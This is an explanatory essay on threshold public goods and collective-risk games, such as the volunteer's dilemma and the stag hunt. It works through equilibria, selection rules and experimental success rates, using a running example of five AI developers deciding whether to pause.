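# Threshold Public Goods and Collective-Risk Games: When Enough Actors Must Hold Back Together

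## What is a threshold game, and when is holding back one?

A threshold game is a situation in which several parties each decide whether to make a sacrifice, and everyone gets the full benefit if enough of them do, including those who sacrificed nothing. If too few do, the sacrifices achieve nothing. Researchers use such games to study voting, cartels, military alliances and climate treaties. The sacrifice is often a contribution of money or effort, but it can also be restraint, such as a company delaying a product that would endanger everyone if too many companies built it.

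The theory dates from the mid-1980s. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed groups whose members each contribute a fixed amount or nothing, and who get the good only if enough of them contribute. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied the case in which one volunteer is enough. Milinski and colleagues (2008) added a risk of loss in their collective-risk experiments, which modelled climate change. If a group missed its target, its members faced a known risk of losing whatever money they had left.

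### From ordinary public goods to thresholds

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is stable in this sense but not necessarily good, so a group can be in one that every member dislikes.

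A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, whether or not they contributed to it. Free riding means enjoying the benefit without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* article describes the usual laboratory version, in which each player starts with some money and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players. Suppose five players have 10 each and the pot is tripled. A player's 10 becomes 30, which gives each player 6, so the contributor loses 4 whatever the others do. Yet each player ends with 30 if all five contribute, and with only 10 if no one does.

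Every contribution to that pot adds the same amount. A threshold public good is instead "lumpy", in the encyclopedia's term, because almost nobody benefits until contributions reach the set level, and then everybody does. A contribution is therefore futile if too few others contribute and superfluous if enough already do. It changes the outcome only when the others are exactly one contribution short.

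Nöldeke and Peña (2020) define the game in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. In it, n players decide simultaneously whether to contribute. If at least k contribute, every player receives a benefit of 1. Each contributor gives up an amount c, between 0 and 1, which is not refunded if fewer than k contribute. A player is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the others contribute, because that player's choice then decides whether everyone receives the benefit. Contributing leaves a pivotal player better off by 1 − c and any other player worse off by c.

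### Five developers

Suppose five frontier developers, companies building AI models at or near the highest level of capability, each have 100 at stake in a disaster that would hit them all. If at least three of them pause, the chance of the disaster falls by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 to each developer, whether or not it paused. Pausing costs a developer 5, even if too few others join. So n = 5 and k = 3, and the cost is a quarter of the benefit (c = 0.25 on Nöldeke and Peña's scale). Only the size of the drop matters, so a fall from 60 to 40 per cent is worth as much as a fall from 25 to 5.

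The table gives one developer's payoffs, counted from a situation in which nobody pauses. "Racing" means going ahead while others may hold back.

| Other developers that pause | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 15 | 20 |

Pausing is the better choice only in the middle row. No developer knows in advance which row it is in, so it is harder to say what rational developers would do.

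The example is simplified and still has to be compared with what real companies face. It assumes that the five developers are identical, that they choose once and simultaneously, that they all know the threshold is three, and that a developer that races takes nothing from those that pause. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax in a model. Bolle (2014), in *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games*, lets players differ in importance by listing which sets of players are sufficient, instead of requiring a set number of them. Some players may then be irreplaceable, as the United States would be in a NATO intervention in a large country. If all the players are interchangeable, Bolle's definition reduces to "k of n".

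### One family, ordered by k

The next table shows what a developer gains or loses by pausing instead of racing, depending on how many of the other four pause. The payoffs are the same as before, and only the number of pauses required changes from row to row. The bottom row has no threshold. Each pause there lowers the chance of disaster by 4 points, so five pauses together still lower it by 20.

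| Pauses required | 0 others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | +15 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| k = 2 | −5 | +15 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| k = 3 | −5 | −5 | +15 | −5 | −5 |
| k = 4 | −5 | −5 | −5 | +15 | −5 |
| k = 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | +15 |
| No threshold | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The top row is the volunteer's dilemma. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) illustrates it with a broken traffic signal on a busy road. One phone call is enough to report it and a second is wasted effort, but if every driver assumes that somebody else will call, nobody does. Diekmann linked such failures to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described in the 1960s. The game is a many-player version of chicken, in which two drivers head for a collision and each wants the other to swerve. Because one volunteer is enough, a volunteer's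 effort may turn out to be unnecessary, but it can't fail because too few others join in.

With k = 5, no developer is tempted to race while the other four pause, because it would ruin the result for itself as well and get 0 instead of 15. This is the stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's version, the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who stays, so the only reason to desert is the suspicion that the partner will. Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, give the example of a cartel whose members must all keep their contract secret.

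In *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players*, Peña and Nöldeke (2023) sort these games by two motives. Greed is the incentive to defect when others cooperate, and fear is the reluctance to cooperate when others may defect. The volunteer's dilemma involves only greed, and the stag hunt involves only fear. The cases in between, which some researchers call teamwork dilemmas, involve both. Peña and Nöldeke suggest calling them "stagdrift" games, after the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, another name for chicken. In the k = 3 example, a developer might race out of fear that too few others will pause, or out of greed because it expects enough others to pause.

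The prisoner's dilemma also combines greed and fear, and it is often the first model people use for arms races and shared dangers. Unlike a threshold game, it has no column with a plus sign. Each player does best by defecting whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer joint cooperation. The bottom row of the table is a game of this kind. A pause brings the developer that makes it a benefit of 4 and a loss of 5, so each developer is always 1 better off racing, yet five pauses would leave each developer 15 better off than none. The total danger averted is the same 20 points as in the rows above, and only the way the benefit builds up is different.

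This affects whether better information could help. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who knew for certain what everyone else was going to do would still defect, so better information changes nothing unless the payoffs change too. In a threshold game where three developers must pause, one that learns that exactly two others will pause has a selfish reason to join them. Some critics of the prisoner's dilemma, cited in the encyclopedia, go further and argue that a cooperation problem would be unsolvable if cooperation were not an equilibrium, so the stag hunt is the better model of problems that people do sometimes solve.

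The contrast fades when players know little about one another. In the encyclopedia's example, a voter who knew that an election depended on one vote would go to the polls. A voter with only a vague idea of the turnout must weigh the definite inconvenience of voting against a tiny chance of deciding the result, and staying home then looks better in every case. The threshold game has in effect turned back into a prisoner's dilemma. The encyclopedia's article therefore reserves the threshold version for small, close-knit groups, and five companies are at least a small group.

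When the threshold is below n, it is also true that more restraint is not always better. If exactly three developers pause, the five together gain 100 and spend 15, a surplus of 85. If all five pause, they still gain 100 but spend 25, so the surplus falls to 75. Peña and Nöldeke prove in general that full cooperation is not the best outcome in such games. It may still be fairer for all five to pause, since when only three do, the two that race get 20 each and the three that pause get 15 each. A group might reasonably accept some waste to share the burden.

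### Holding back as a contribution

Requiring at least k of n actors to hold back is the same as allowing at most n − k to go ahead. With five developers and a threshold of three, two can race without undoing the protection, but a third cannot. It takes n − k + 1 racers to bring the danger back. With five developers, that means one racer if k = 5 and all five if k = 1. If k = 3, any three developers can avert the danger by pausing or bring it back by racing.

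Bolle and Spiller formalize this by swapping the labels "contribute" and "do not contribute", replacing k with n − k + 1, and measuring payoffs from the new starting point, which leaves the incentives unchanged. In the mirrored game, "contributing" is profitable for the individual but produces a public bad once too many people do it, which is a fair description of racing.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether people treat the two versions alike. Bolle and Spiller tested groups of four at every threshold from one to four, in both versions, and found the mirrored behaviour that the theory predicts. Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman (1998), in *Public good provision and public bad prevention*, used groups of five with a threshold of three. Behaviour in the two versions was similar for about five rounds, then diverged over the remaining fifteen, with cooperation declining when the task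 was to prevent something bad. Their groups stayed together for all twenty rounds, while Bolle and Spiller reshuffled theirs over eight, so the logical equivalence may be a poorer guide to how people behave when they deal with each other for a long time, as companies in one industry do.

Many kinds of restraint are not threshold public goods. For restraint to be one, the danger must change sharply when the number of actors holding back crosses a threshold, as the bottom row of the table shows, and the resulting safety must also reach those who held back. Peña and Nöldeke treat traffic, crowded bars and overused commons as congestion games, in which staying out is the cooperative act but the benefit goes to those who go in. A commuter who leaves the car at home clears the road for other drivers but gains nothing when others leave their cars at home too.

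The philosopher Philip Pettit, as summarised in the encyclopedia, describes a more serious exception. In some dilemmas, a lone defector can leave the cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In Pettit's example, one armed holdout can subjugate everyone who has disarmed. In the five-developer example, a developer can lose at most 5 by pausing. If a racer could use its lead to crush the others, the possible loss would be far larger, and the game might no longer be a threshold game.

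### Amounts, refunds and losses

So far each player has faced a yes-or-no choice. In many experiments players instead choose how much to contribute, and the group gets the good if the total reaches a provision point. The players then have to settle how much each will contribute, rather than which of them will. Three pauses cost the developers 15 in total, and if developers could hold back partially, the five could split that cost at 3 each. It would also be easier to fix a small shortfall, because anyone with something left could make up the difference.

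The game also depends on whether contributors get their money back if the attempt fails. Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed both versions. A refund removes the fear of contributing for nothing but not the temptation to free-ride. The example has no refund because six months of lost development, unlike money, are hard to return. However, a developer that promised to pause only if two others did so would have something like a refund.

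Finally, the benefit may be a gain or an averted loss. Mathematically, this only changes the starting point, but averted losses are usually matters of probability. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (2018) draws this contrast between ordinary public goods games and the collective-risk game, in which players contribute over several rounds and the risk of a collective loss vanishes if they reach the target. For the five developers, three pauses make the disaster only less likely, so all five might pause and still suffer it, or all might race and avoid it. Valuing the 20-point drop at exactly 20 assumes that players multiply stakes by probabilities and care about nothing else. Bolle makes the same convenient assumption, but people facing a probable loss may well behave differently.

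## What would rational players do when k of n must hold back?

Game theorists predict how rational players will behave by finding Nash equilibria, and a threshold game usually has several. In the five-developer example, at least three developers must pause to avert a danger. Averting it is worth 20 to each developer, and a developer that pauses lowers its own payoff by 5. The easiest equilibria to find are the pure ones, in which each developer either pauses or races with certainty.

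### Ten trios and a trap

Suppose exactly three developers pause. A pauser's payoff would drop from 15 to 0 if it raced instead, and a racer's would drop from 20 to 15 if it paused. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. If one, two, four or five pause, any one of the pausers could gain 5 by racing instead, without changing the outcome.

Any three of the five developers can be the ones that pause, so there are ten of these equilibria. In general there are C(n, k), the number of ways of choosing k players from n. If k is at least 2, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody pauses, since a developer that paused alone would lose 5 without averting the danger. The volunteer's dilemma, where one pause is enough, has no such equilibrium, because a developer that sees the other four racing can avert the danger by itself and gain 15.

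Palfrey and Rosenthal found that it is always an equilibrium for the efficient number of players to contribute. McBride (2003) notes that this result assumes everyone knows the threshold, and that inefficient equilibria can exist alongside the efficient one. The developers therefore must settle on one of the ten trios, and each developer prefers the four trios that leave it out. Bolle considers this kind of coordination difficult because no such equilibrium is better for everyone than another. If one member of the trio wrongly believes it is not needed, the other two pause for nothing.

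### When nobody knows who will pause

If nothing distinguishes the developers, there is no obvious choice of which three would pause, so it makes sense to look for equilibria in which they all behave alike. With three pauses required, the only pure equilibrium of this kind is all five racing. In the others, which are mixed, each developer pauses with the same probability p.

Companies don't choose their product plans at random, so p is more realistically read as the probability that a developer's rivals should assign to its pausing. The game theorist John Harsanyi showed that mixed equilibria can arise in this way when each player makes a definite choice but has payoffs that vary slightly in ways the others can't observe. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) discusses this result.

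A developer will randomise only if pausing and racing pay equally well. Pausing costs c for certain. It brings the benefit b only if the developer is pivotal, so the chance that exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 pause must equal c/b:

C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k) = c/b

The first factor is the number of possible sets of k − 1 other pausers. The second is the chance that everyone in such a set pauses, and the third is the chance that the remaining n − k players all race.

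When k is strictly between 1 and n, the left side is 0 at both p = 0 and p = 1, because a developer is never pivotal if none of the others pause or if all of them do. In between, it has a single peak at p = (k − 1)/(n − 1), where the slope of its logarithm, (k − 1)/p − (n − k)/(1 − p), is 0. At this p, an average of k − 1 other developers pause.

The peak's height is a developer's greatest possible chance of being pivotal when everyone uses the same p. If c/b is higher than that, pausing isn't worth its cost at any p, and "nobody pauses" is the only symmetric equilibrium. The critical cost is the peak's height times b. Above it, the designated trios are still equilibria as long as c is less than b. Developers may therefore be able to arrange a pause by agreement even when c is too high for one to arise without an agreement.

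In the example, the condition is 6p²(1 − p)² = 0.25. The left side peaks at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.375, so the critical cost is 7.5. The actual cost of 5 is below that, and the equation has two solutions:

- At p ≈ 0.71, at least three developers pause in about 86 per cent of plays.
- At p ≈ 0.29, at least three pause in about 14 per cent of plays.

At p ≈ 0.71, the chance that at least three of the other four developers pause is about 68 per cent, which gives a racer an expected payoff of 13.5. A pauser expects the same, because pausing and racing have equal expected payoffs in a mixed equilibrium. Even the pausers in a designated trio do better, with 15 each, while the free riders get 20. The equilibrium at p ≈ 0.71 is wasteful because the group falls short in about 14 per cent of plays, and in about 56 per cent four or five developers pause when three would be enough. In the worse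 mixed equilibrium, each developer's expected payoff is about 1.5.

That worse equilibrium is better understood as a tipping point than as a prediction. Leo's *Complainer's Dilemma* explains why, using a version of the game in which an official fixes a problem only after m people complain. If everyone becomes slightly more likely to act than at the lower solution, each player is more likely to be pivotal, so acting becomes more attractive and p keeps rising until it reaches the higher solution. If p falls slightly below the lower solution, acting becomes less attractive and p slides to zero. At the higher solution, extra participation makes each player less likely to be pivotal, so small disturbances correct themselves. The equilibrium in which nobody acts is also stable.

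### Commitments and refunds

In other equilibria, some players make a definite choice and the others randomise. Bolle and Spiller describe how to find these by solving the smaller game that the remaining players face. If one of the five developers is certain to pause, the other four need two more pauses. In their better mixed equilibrium, each of the four pauses with a probability of about 0.64 instead of 0.71. The group still succeeds in about 86 per cent of plays, because the others' lower probability of pausing almost exactly offsets the effect of the commitment. The committed developer gets about 12.3 and the others about 14.1.

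A second firm commitment matters more because the remaining three developers then need only one more pause. They face a volunteer's dilemma, in which all three racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Refunds can remove the tipping point as well. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that every mixed equilibrium without refunds has a counterpart with refunds in which more people are expected to contribute. In the example, p rises only from about 0.71 to 0.73, and the chance of success from 86 to 87 per cent. Nöldeke and Peña point out, however, that the game with refunds has just one symmetric equilibrium in which people contribute, and that it exists whenever the cost is lower than the benefit, so there is no longer a critical cost. Pausing is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the others will pause, because players get their contribution back if the attempt fails.

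### From one volunteer to all five

The pivot condition has a simple solution when k = 1 or k = n. With k = 1, a developer is pivotal only if all the others race, so (1 − p)^(n − 1) = c/b. With five developers, p is about 0.29 and at least one developer pauses in about 82 per cent of plays. Each developer gets 15 on average, the same as it would get by pausing for certain.

With k = n, a developer is pivotal only if all the others pause, so p^(n − 1) = c/b and p is about 0.71. This mixed equilibrium is unstable, all five developers pause in only about 18 per cent of plays, and the average payoff is 0. In the pure equilibrium where all five pause, each gets 15.

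The table shows the best symmetric equilibrium for each threshold, with the benefit still at 20 and the cost at 5. The last column gives the tipping point. If each developer expects each of the others to pause with a probability below this point, they will all race.

| Pauses required | Chance that each developer pauses | Chance of success | Payoff per developer | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
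| k = 1 | 29% | 82% | 15.0 | none |
| k = 2 | 50% | 81% | 13.8 | 8% |
| k = 3 | 71% | 86% | 13.5 | 29% |
| k = 4 | 92% | 95% | 14.3 | 50% |
| k = 5 | 100% | 100% | 15.0 | 71% |

A higher threshold requires more players to contribute, but it leaves less room for free riding. Bolle proves that players do at least as well when the rules require everyone to contribute and everyone does so as they do under mixed play at a lower threshold. In the example, requiring all five developers to pause when three pauses would avert the danger wastes 10 in total, yet each developer gets 15 instead of 13.5. Attempted free riding causes larger losses than the unnecessary pauses do.

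A stricter requirement improves the good equilibrium but makes it harder to reach, as the last column shows. With k = 3, a developer needs only modest confidence in the others before pausing makes sense, but with k = 5, it must believe that each of them is more than 71 per cent likely to pause.

### Larger groups

Whether more players make restraint harder depends partly on how the threshold changes as the group grows. Nöldeke and Peña keep k fixed and prove that, in the best symmetric equilibrium, each player's probability of contributing, the payoff and the chance of success all fall as n rises. A larger group has more potential contributors, but each is so much less willing to contribute that success becomes less likely. For k = 1, the chance that anybody volunteers also falls with group size, although the payoff stays the same.

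Sometimes cooperation stops once a group reaches a certain size. In Nöldeke and Peña's example with k = 6 and a cost of one fifth of the benefit, a group of 22 can still sustain some contributions but a group of 23 can't. At the running example's cost of 5, however, three pauses remain possible in a group of any size, and the chance of success levels off at about 49 per cent. If the cost were 6, voluntary pausing would be possible with eleven developers but not with twelve.

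In other situations, the number of players who can safely defect stays fixed as the group grows. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) gives the example of a hacker who attacks an organisation only if enough employees have left a way in. A big organisation can tolerate no more careless employees than a small one, so nearly all the additional staff must be careful. For a group of a given size this is the same game as before, but k now grows with the group.

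In this version, each player becomes more likely to cooperate as the group grows, as long as the cost stays below the critical level. Adding a player who must also cooperate makes everyone more likely to be pivotal, so shirking has to become rarer before players are again indifferent between cooperating and shirking. The payoff still falls, and the chance of success can increase or decrease.

The next table compares the original example with groups of ten, again with a benefit of 20 and a cost of 5.

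| | 3 of 5 must pause | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cost | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Chance that each developer pauses | 71% | 32% | 60% | 86% |
| Chance of success | 86% | 66% | 64% | 84% |
| Payoff per developer | 13.5 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Tipping point | 29% | 14% | 51% | 68% |

The critical cost is the same whether three or eight of ten developers must pause. A developer is pivotal in the first case when exactly two of the other nine pause, and in the second when exactly two race, so the calculation is the same with the roles exchanged. But the outcomes are very different. If two developers can race without causing failure, doubling the size of the group barely reduces the chance of success, from 86 to 84 per cent, but raises the tipping point from 29 to 68 per cent. Developers therefore need far more confidence in one another for cooperation to start.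 Peña and colleagues prove that in very large groups the range of starting points that lead to cooperation shrinks to nothing.

The column for six of ten keeps the original three-fifths proportion. The good equilibrium is close to disappearing, with each developer pausing 60 per cent of the time and a tipping point at 51 per cent. At nine of fifteen, the critical cost would be about 4.2, and the only symmetric equilibrium left would be the one in which nobody pauses. Palfrey and Rosenthal argued that if the threshold grows in proportion to the group, the good equilibrium eventually disappears at any positive cost.

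These results assume that all players know each other's costs and benefits. Nöldeke and Peña warn that the results can change when this information is private. For instance, in one version of the volunteer's dilemma with private costs and benefits, equilibrium payoffs rise with group size.

The outcome also depends on how much each player has to give up. Leo shows this for officials who choose both how many complaints to require and how much effort a complaint takes. Among policies for large groups that screen out the same trivial problems, those that require more complaints but less effort for each are less likely to leave a serious problem unreported. In one calculation, raising the threshold from 2 complaints to 10,000, while cutting the effort per complaint about a hundredfold, reduces failures from 36 to 19 per cent. So a high threshold need not be an obstacle if each contribution is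 small enough. The five developers can't lower the burden in this way, because what they give up by pausing is fixed.

### Choosing among the equilibria

When three of the five developers must pause, the game has two stable symmetric equilibria. Either all five race, or each pauses with a probability of about 0.71. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a general theory for choosing among equilibria, and two of its criteria matter most here. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that is better for every player, while risk dominance favours the one that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. The theory ranks payoff dominance first, so in symmetric games like this one it selects the better mixed equilibrium for k = 3 and the equilibrium in which everyone pauses for k = 5.

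Van Damme and Carlsson are not convinced by the argument for payoff dominance, which is that players who could talk would agree on the better equilibrium, so they should be able to work that out without talking. They ask whether you would accept a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet but costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both gain if you both accept, but Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate, even after a conversation.

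Theorists who take this worry seriously still disagree about the answer. Van Damme and Carlsson compared four ways of allowing for players' uncertainty in stag hunts. All four give the same result with two players, but they generally differ with more. The table applies them to the case where all five developers must pause.

| Selection rule | What a developer in effect assumes about the other four | All five pause if the cost is below |
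|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | They will choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone | 20 |
| Güth's stability criterion | They will act as a bloc, equally likely to pause or race | 10 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each pauses independently, with probability 1 − c/b | 5.5 |
| Van Damme and Carlsson's payoff uncertainty | Any number from zero to four is equally likely to pause | 4 |
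| Güth and Kalkofen's resistance dominance | Each pauses independently, with probability 0.5 | 1.25 |

At the actual cost of 5, the first three rules predict that all five developers pause, and the last two predict that none do. Much of the difference comes from how closely each rule assumes the others' choices are linked. Relying on four others is no riskier than relying on one if they move as a bloc, but if they decide independently, all four must separately choose to pause.

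Van Damme and Carlsson's own rule is the only one of the four that they derive from a fully specified game. In that game, each player sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of what the safe option is worth. A hunter who sees a forest full of hares will certainly abandon the stag. One who sees slightly fewer hares will worry that another hunter has seen more, and will abandon it too. The same reasoning then applies, step by step, to hunters who have seen far fewer hares. But the conclusion depends on the kind of uncertainty. If temptations are rare and arise independently for each hunter, this chain of reasoning doesn't get started, and cooperation can survive even when hunters give up much more to cooperate.

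When three developers must pause, a small change in the cost of pausing can change which equilibrium is risk dominant. In Bolle and Spiller's version of risk dominance, each player starts by believing that the others' probability of contributing is halfway between the two equilibria. For the five developers this is about 0.36, which gives each a 32 per cent chance of being pivotal. That is more than the 25 per cent needed to make pausing worthwhile, so the cooperative equilibrium is selected. If a pause cost 6 instead of 5, the same procedure would select the equilibrium in which everyone races. It also selected the equilibrium in which nobody contributes in Bolle and Spiller's own four-player games with thresholds of three and four, where contributing cost 40 per cent of the benefit.

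Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, drop the assumption that players reason their way to an equilibrium. Players instead revise their choices one at a time, usually for the better but with occasional mistakes. If mistakes are rare, the group spends most of its time in the state where one player's benefit minus everyone's costs is highest. For a k-of-n game, this means comparing b, one developer's benefit, with kc, the total cost of the necessary pauses. Three pauses cost 15, less than the benefit of 20, so one of the ten possible trios would usually be pausing. Four pauses cost exactly 20, a tie, and five cost 25, so with k = 5 the developers would mostly race.

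The mixed equilibria themselves are also open to doubt. In a volunteer's dilemma with unequal costs, they imply that players with higher costs volunteer more often, because each player's probability has to keep the others indifferent. Nöldeke and Peña add that identical behaviour is not a reasonable assumption when players meet repeatedly and can respond to what the others did before. Companies in one industry know each other's names and records, so they have more information than the players in these models. People also do not necessarily follow the selection rules. Bolle and Spiller (2021), in *Cooperation against all predictions*, report cooperation rates of 70.3 to 99.7 per cent in four stag hunts where three prominent rules favoured nobody cooperating.

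## How often do groups reach a fixed threshold in the laboratory?

People in threshold experiments usually contribute more than the pessimistic selection rules predict, but their groups often miss the target. Some experiments use yes-or-no choices like the five developers', and others let players choose how much to give.

### Yes-or-no games

Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, tested groups of four at every possible threshold. More than 400 people took part at two German universities. Each played 32 rounds, eight at each threshold, and the computer reshuffled the groups after each round. Players learned how many members of their group had contributed but not which ones, so nobody could build a reputation.

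Combining four thresholds with four sets of payoffs gives sixteen games. In the first set, contributing cost every player 40 per cent of the benefit from success. In the second, the cost ranged from 22.5 to 30 per cent, which is closest to the developers' 25 per cent. In the third, it ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. The fourth reversed the first, so that players had to refrain from something profitable to prevent a public bad.

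The table gives the average contribution rate in the three sets where players provided a good, with an estimated success rate in brackets. Spiller and Bolle report only contribution rates. The estimates assume that group members decide independently and that each contributes at the average rate for players of the same type.

| Contributors required | Cost 40% of benefit | Cost 22.5–30% | Cost 10–40% |
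|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 36% (83%) | 37% (85%) | 38% (88%) |
| 2 of 4 | 53% (72%) | 55% (77%) | 55% (78%) |
| 3 of 4 | 62% (51%) | 70% (66%) | 77% (78%) |
| 4 of 4 | 77% (36%) | 96% (83%) | 93% (75%) |

Contribution rates rise with the threshold in every column. Spiller and Bolle infer that the wish to meet a higher threshold outweighs the fear of wasting a contribution. But when contributing costs 40 per cent of the benefit, contribution rates don't rise fast enough to offset the higher threshold, and the estimated success rate falls from 83 to 36 per cent. In the better symmetric equilibrium, players would contribute 26, 46, 78 and 100 per cent of the time as the threshold rises from one to four, and groups would succeed 71, 63, 79 and 100 per cent of the time. Real players contribute more often than in this equilibrium when the threshold is one or two, and less often when it is three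 or four.

Experience helps a lot when everyone must take part. Bolle and Spiller found that about 90 per cent of players contributed in the second half of the sessions in the four-of-four game with the 40 per cent cost. At that rate, roughly two thirds of groups would succeed.

The results from games in which all four players must contribute again count against risk dominance and van Damme and Carlsson's payoff uncertainty, which both predict that nobody contributes. Payoff dominance comes much closer to the results, but Spiller and Bolle's tests also reject it as an exact prediction.

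The mixed equilibria also wrongly predict that players with higher costs will contribute more often. Where costs ranged from 10 to 40 per cent and one volunteer was enough, players with the lowest cost volunteered 68 per cent of the time and those with the highest 28 per cent. This helps efficiency, because the players who contribute tend to be those with lower costs.

A more basic difficulty is that people in identical positions behave differently. In the games where all players had the same ratio of cost to benefit, about 26 per cent of players contributed in all eight rounds at a given threshold and 14 per cent contributed in none. Spiller and Bolle conclude that no theory that assumes identical players can describe this. *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection* (Bolle, 2017) fits a model with several types of player to the same data. Between 10 and 20 per cent of players always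 contribute, about 5 per cent never do, and most of the others choose an equilibrium that they consider both fair and efficient. Harsanyi and Selten's theory does fairly well for one meant to cover all players, accounting for 40 per cent of decisions in the games with equal cost-benefit ratios.

The odds that a player would contribute were roughly two and a half times as high if they had been pivotal in the previous round, even though they now faced a new group.

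Cooperation isn't always this strong. Spiller and Bolle cite stag hunts by Feltovich and Grossman (2013), with two to seven players, in which only 37 to 45 per cent contributed when they couldn't talk beforehand. Group size made no difference in these games. Bolle also reviews volunteer's dilemma experiments, which did not show the predicted fall in success as groups grow.

Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, ran sessions that allow a rough check of the critical cost. The same ten players stayed together for up to 25 rounds. Each received 10 tokens per round and could give all of them or none, and the group met the threshold if at least five contributed. Under the pivot condition, voluntary contributions can persist in this game only if the cost of contributing is below 26 per cent of the benefit. Since contributing cost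 10 tokens, the reward for success had to be at least 38 tokens per player.

Groups succeeded more often above that line than below it. At rewards of 30 or less, no group succeeded more than three times. At a reward of 40, one group succeeded nine times in 25 rounds and another seven. At a reward of 85, the only group succeeded 23 times, or 92 per cent, close to the predicted rate of about 90 per cent. The prediction is less accurate at 40, where the theory gives a success rate of about 60 per cent. But the good equilibrium there, with each player contributing 49 per cent of the time, is very close to the tipping point at 40 per cent, so a few discouraging rounds could easily push a group below it.

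### Choosing how much to give

When players choose how much to contribute, economists call the game the provision-point mechanism. Suppose each of the five developers could hold back partially, sacrificing any amount from 0 to 5, and the chance of disaster fell once their combined sacrifice reached 15. The benefit to each is still 20.

Any division that adds up to exactly 15 is then an equilibrium. If all five developers give 3, one that gives less saves at most 3 and loses 20, while one that gives more wastes the extra. The same reasoning applies if three developers give 5 and two give nothing, or if they give 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. In general, as Cadsby and Maynes explain, contributions must add up to the target, and no player may give more than the good is worth to them. There are infinitely many such divisions, and each player prefers those in which the others give more.

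Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because no developer can supply 15 alone. A money-back guarantee doesn't remove the equilibria in which the group misses the threshold, and at first it seems to add more. If every developer offers 1, the group falls 10 short. No developer can close that gap alone, and none gains by withdrawing an offer that will be refunded anyway.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) proved that these failed equilibria are fragile when players get refunds and know one another's valuations. They first ruled out any offer that is sometimes worse than an alternative and never better, then assumed that each player occasionally makes a small mistake. The others might then come close to the target by accident, so a player should offer enough to reach it in that case, since the offer is refunded if the attempt fails. In the only equilibria that survive, the total exactly meets the provision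 point and nobody pays more than their benefit.

Real groups are much less precise. *Uniform Price Mechanisms for Threshold Public Goods Provision* (Li, Anderson and Swallow, 2012) reports how often groups hit the target exactly in two earlier experiments with refunds. Bagnoli and McKee's groups of five did so in 54 per cent of rounds, and Marks and Croson's groups in 34 per cent. When Marks and Croson also returned any excess in proportion to what people had given, the figure was 7 per cent.

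Letting players choose how much to give still helps groups cooperate. In sessions with a target of 50 tokens, Cadsby and Maynes found that it raised total contributions in the last five rounds by about 11 tokens compared with the all-or-nothing rule. They attribute this to the equal split, which gives players an obvious share to aim for. In the groups that ended up near the target, 45 per cent of players gave exactly an equal share in the first round, but only 24 per cent did so in the last five. Some groups reached an equilibrium and then abandoned it, presumably because members who were giving more than others cut back to make the others contribute.

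### Step return and net reward

The step return is the total benefit to all players if the group succeeds, divided by the provision point, which is the total they must contribute. In a widely used design, five players have 55 tokens each, the provision point is 125, and each player receives 50 if the group succeeds, so the step return is 5 × 50 ÷ 125 = 2. For the five developers, it is 5 × 20 ÷ 15, or about 6.7.

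Croson and Marks (2000) found in a meta-analysis that contributions tended to be higher when the step return was higher. They then tested this by changing only the benefit in the five-player design. Alberti and Cartwright (2010) list the results in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* Groups succeeded in 33 per cent of rounds at a step return of 1.2, 59 per cent at 2, and 63 per cent at 3. Most of the improvement came from raising the step return from 1.2, where the project is barely worthwhile, to 2, where it clearly is. Each figure is based on only four groups, so the difference between 59 and 63 per cent could easily be due to chance.

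The step return is a ratio, but players might care more about the absolute gain. This gain, called the net reward, is one player's benefit minus an equal share of the cost, which is 50 − 25 = 25 tokens in the standard design and 20 − 3 = 17 for a developer. Raising the benefit increases both measures, so Croson and Marks's experiment could not separate their effects. Cadsby and colleagues, who disagreed about which measure matters, ran a joint experiment to settle the question and published it in 2008. The success rates below are from Alberti and Cartwright's review. All groups had five players with 55 tokens each.

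| Provision point | Benefit per player | Step return | Net reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 26 | 2.0 | 13 | 54% |
| 125 | 50 | 2.0 | 25 | 44% |
| 220 | 88 | 2.0 | 44 | 54% |
| 220 | 69 | 1.6 | 25 | 30% |
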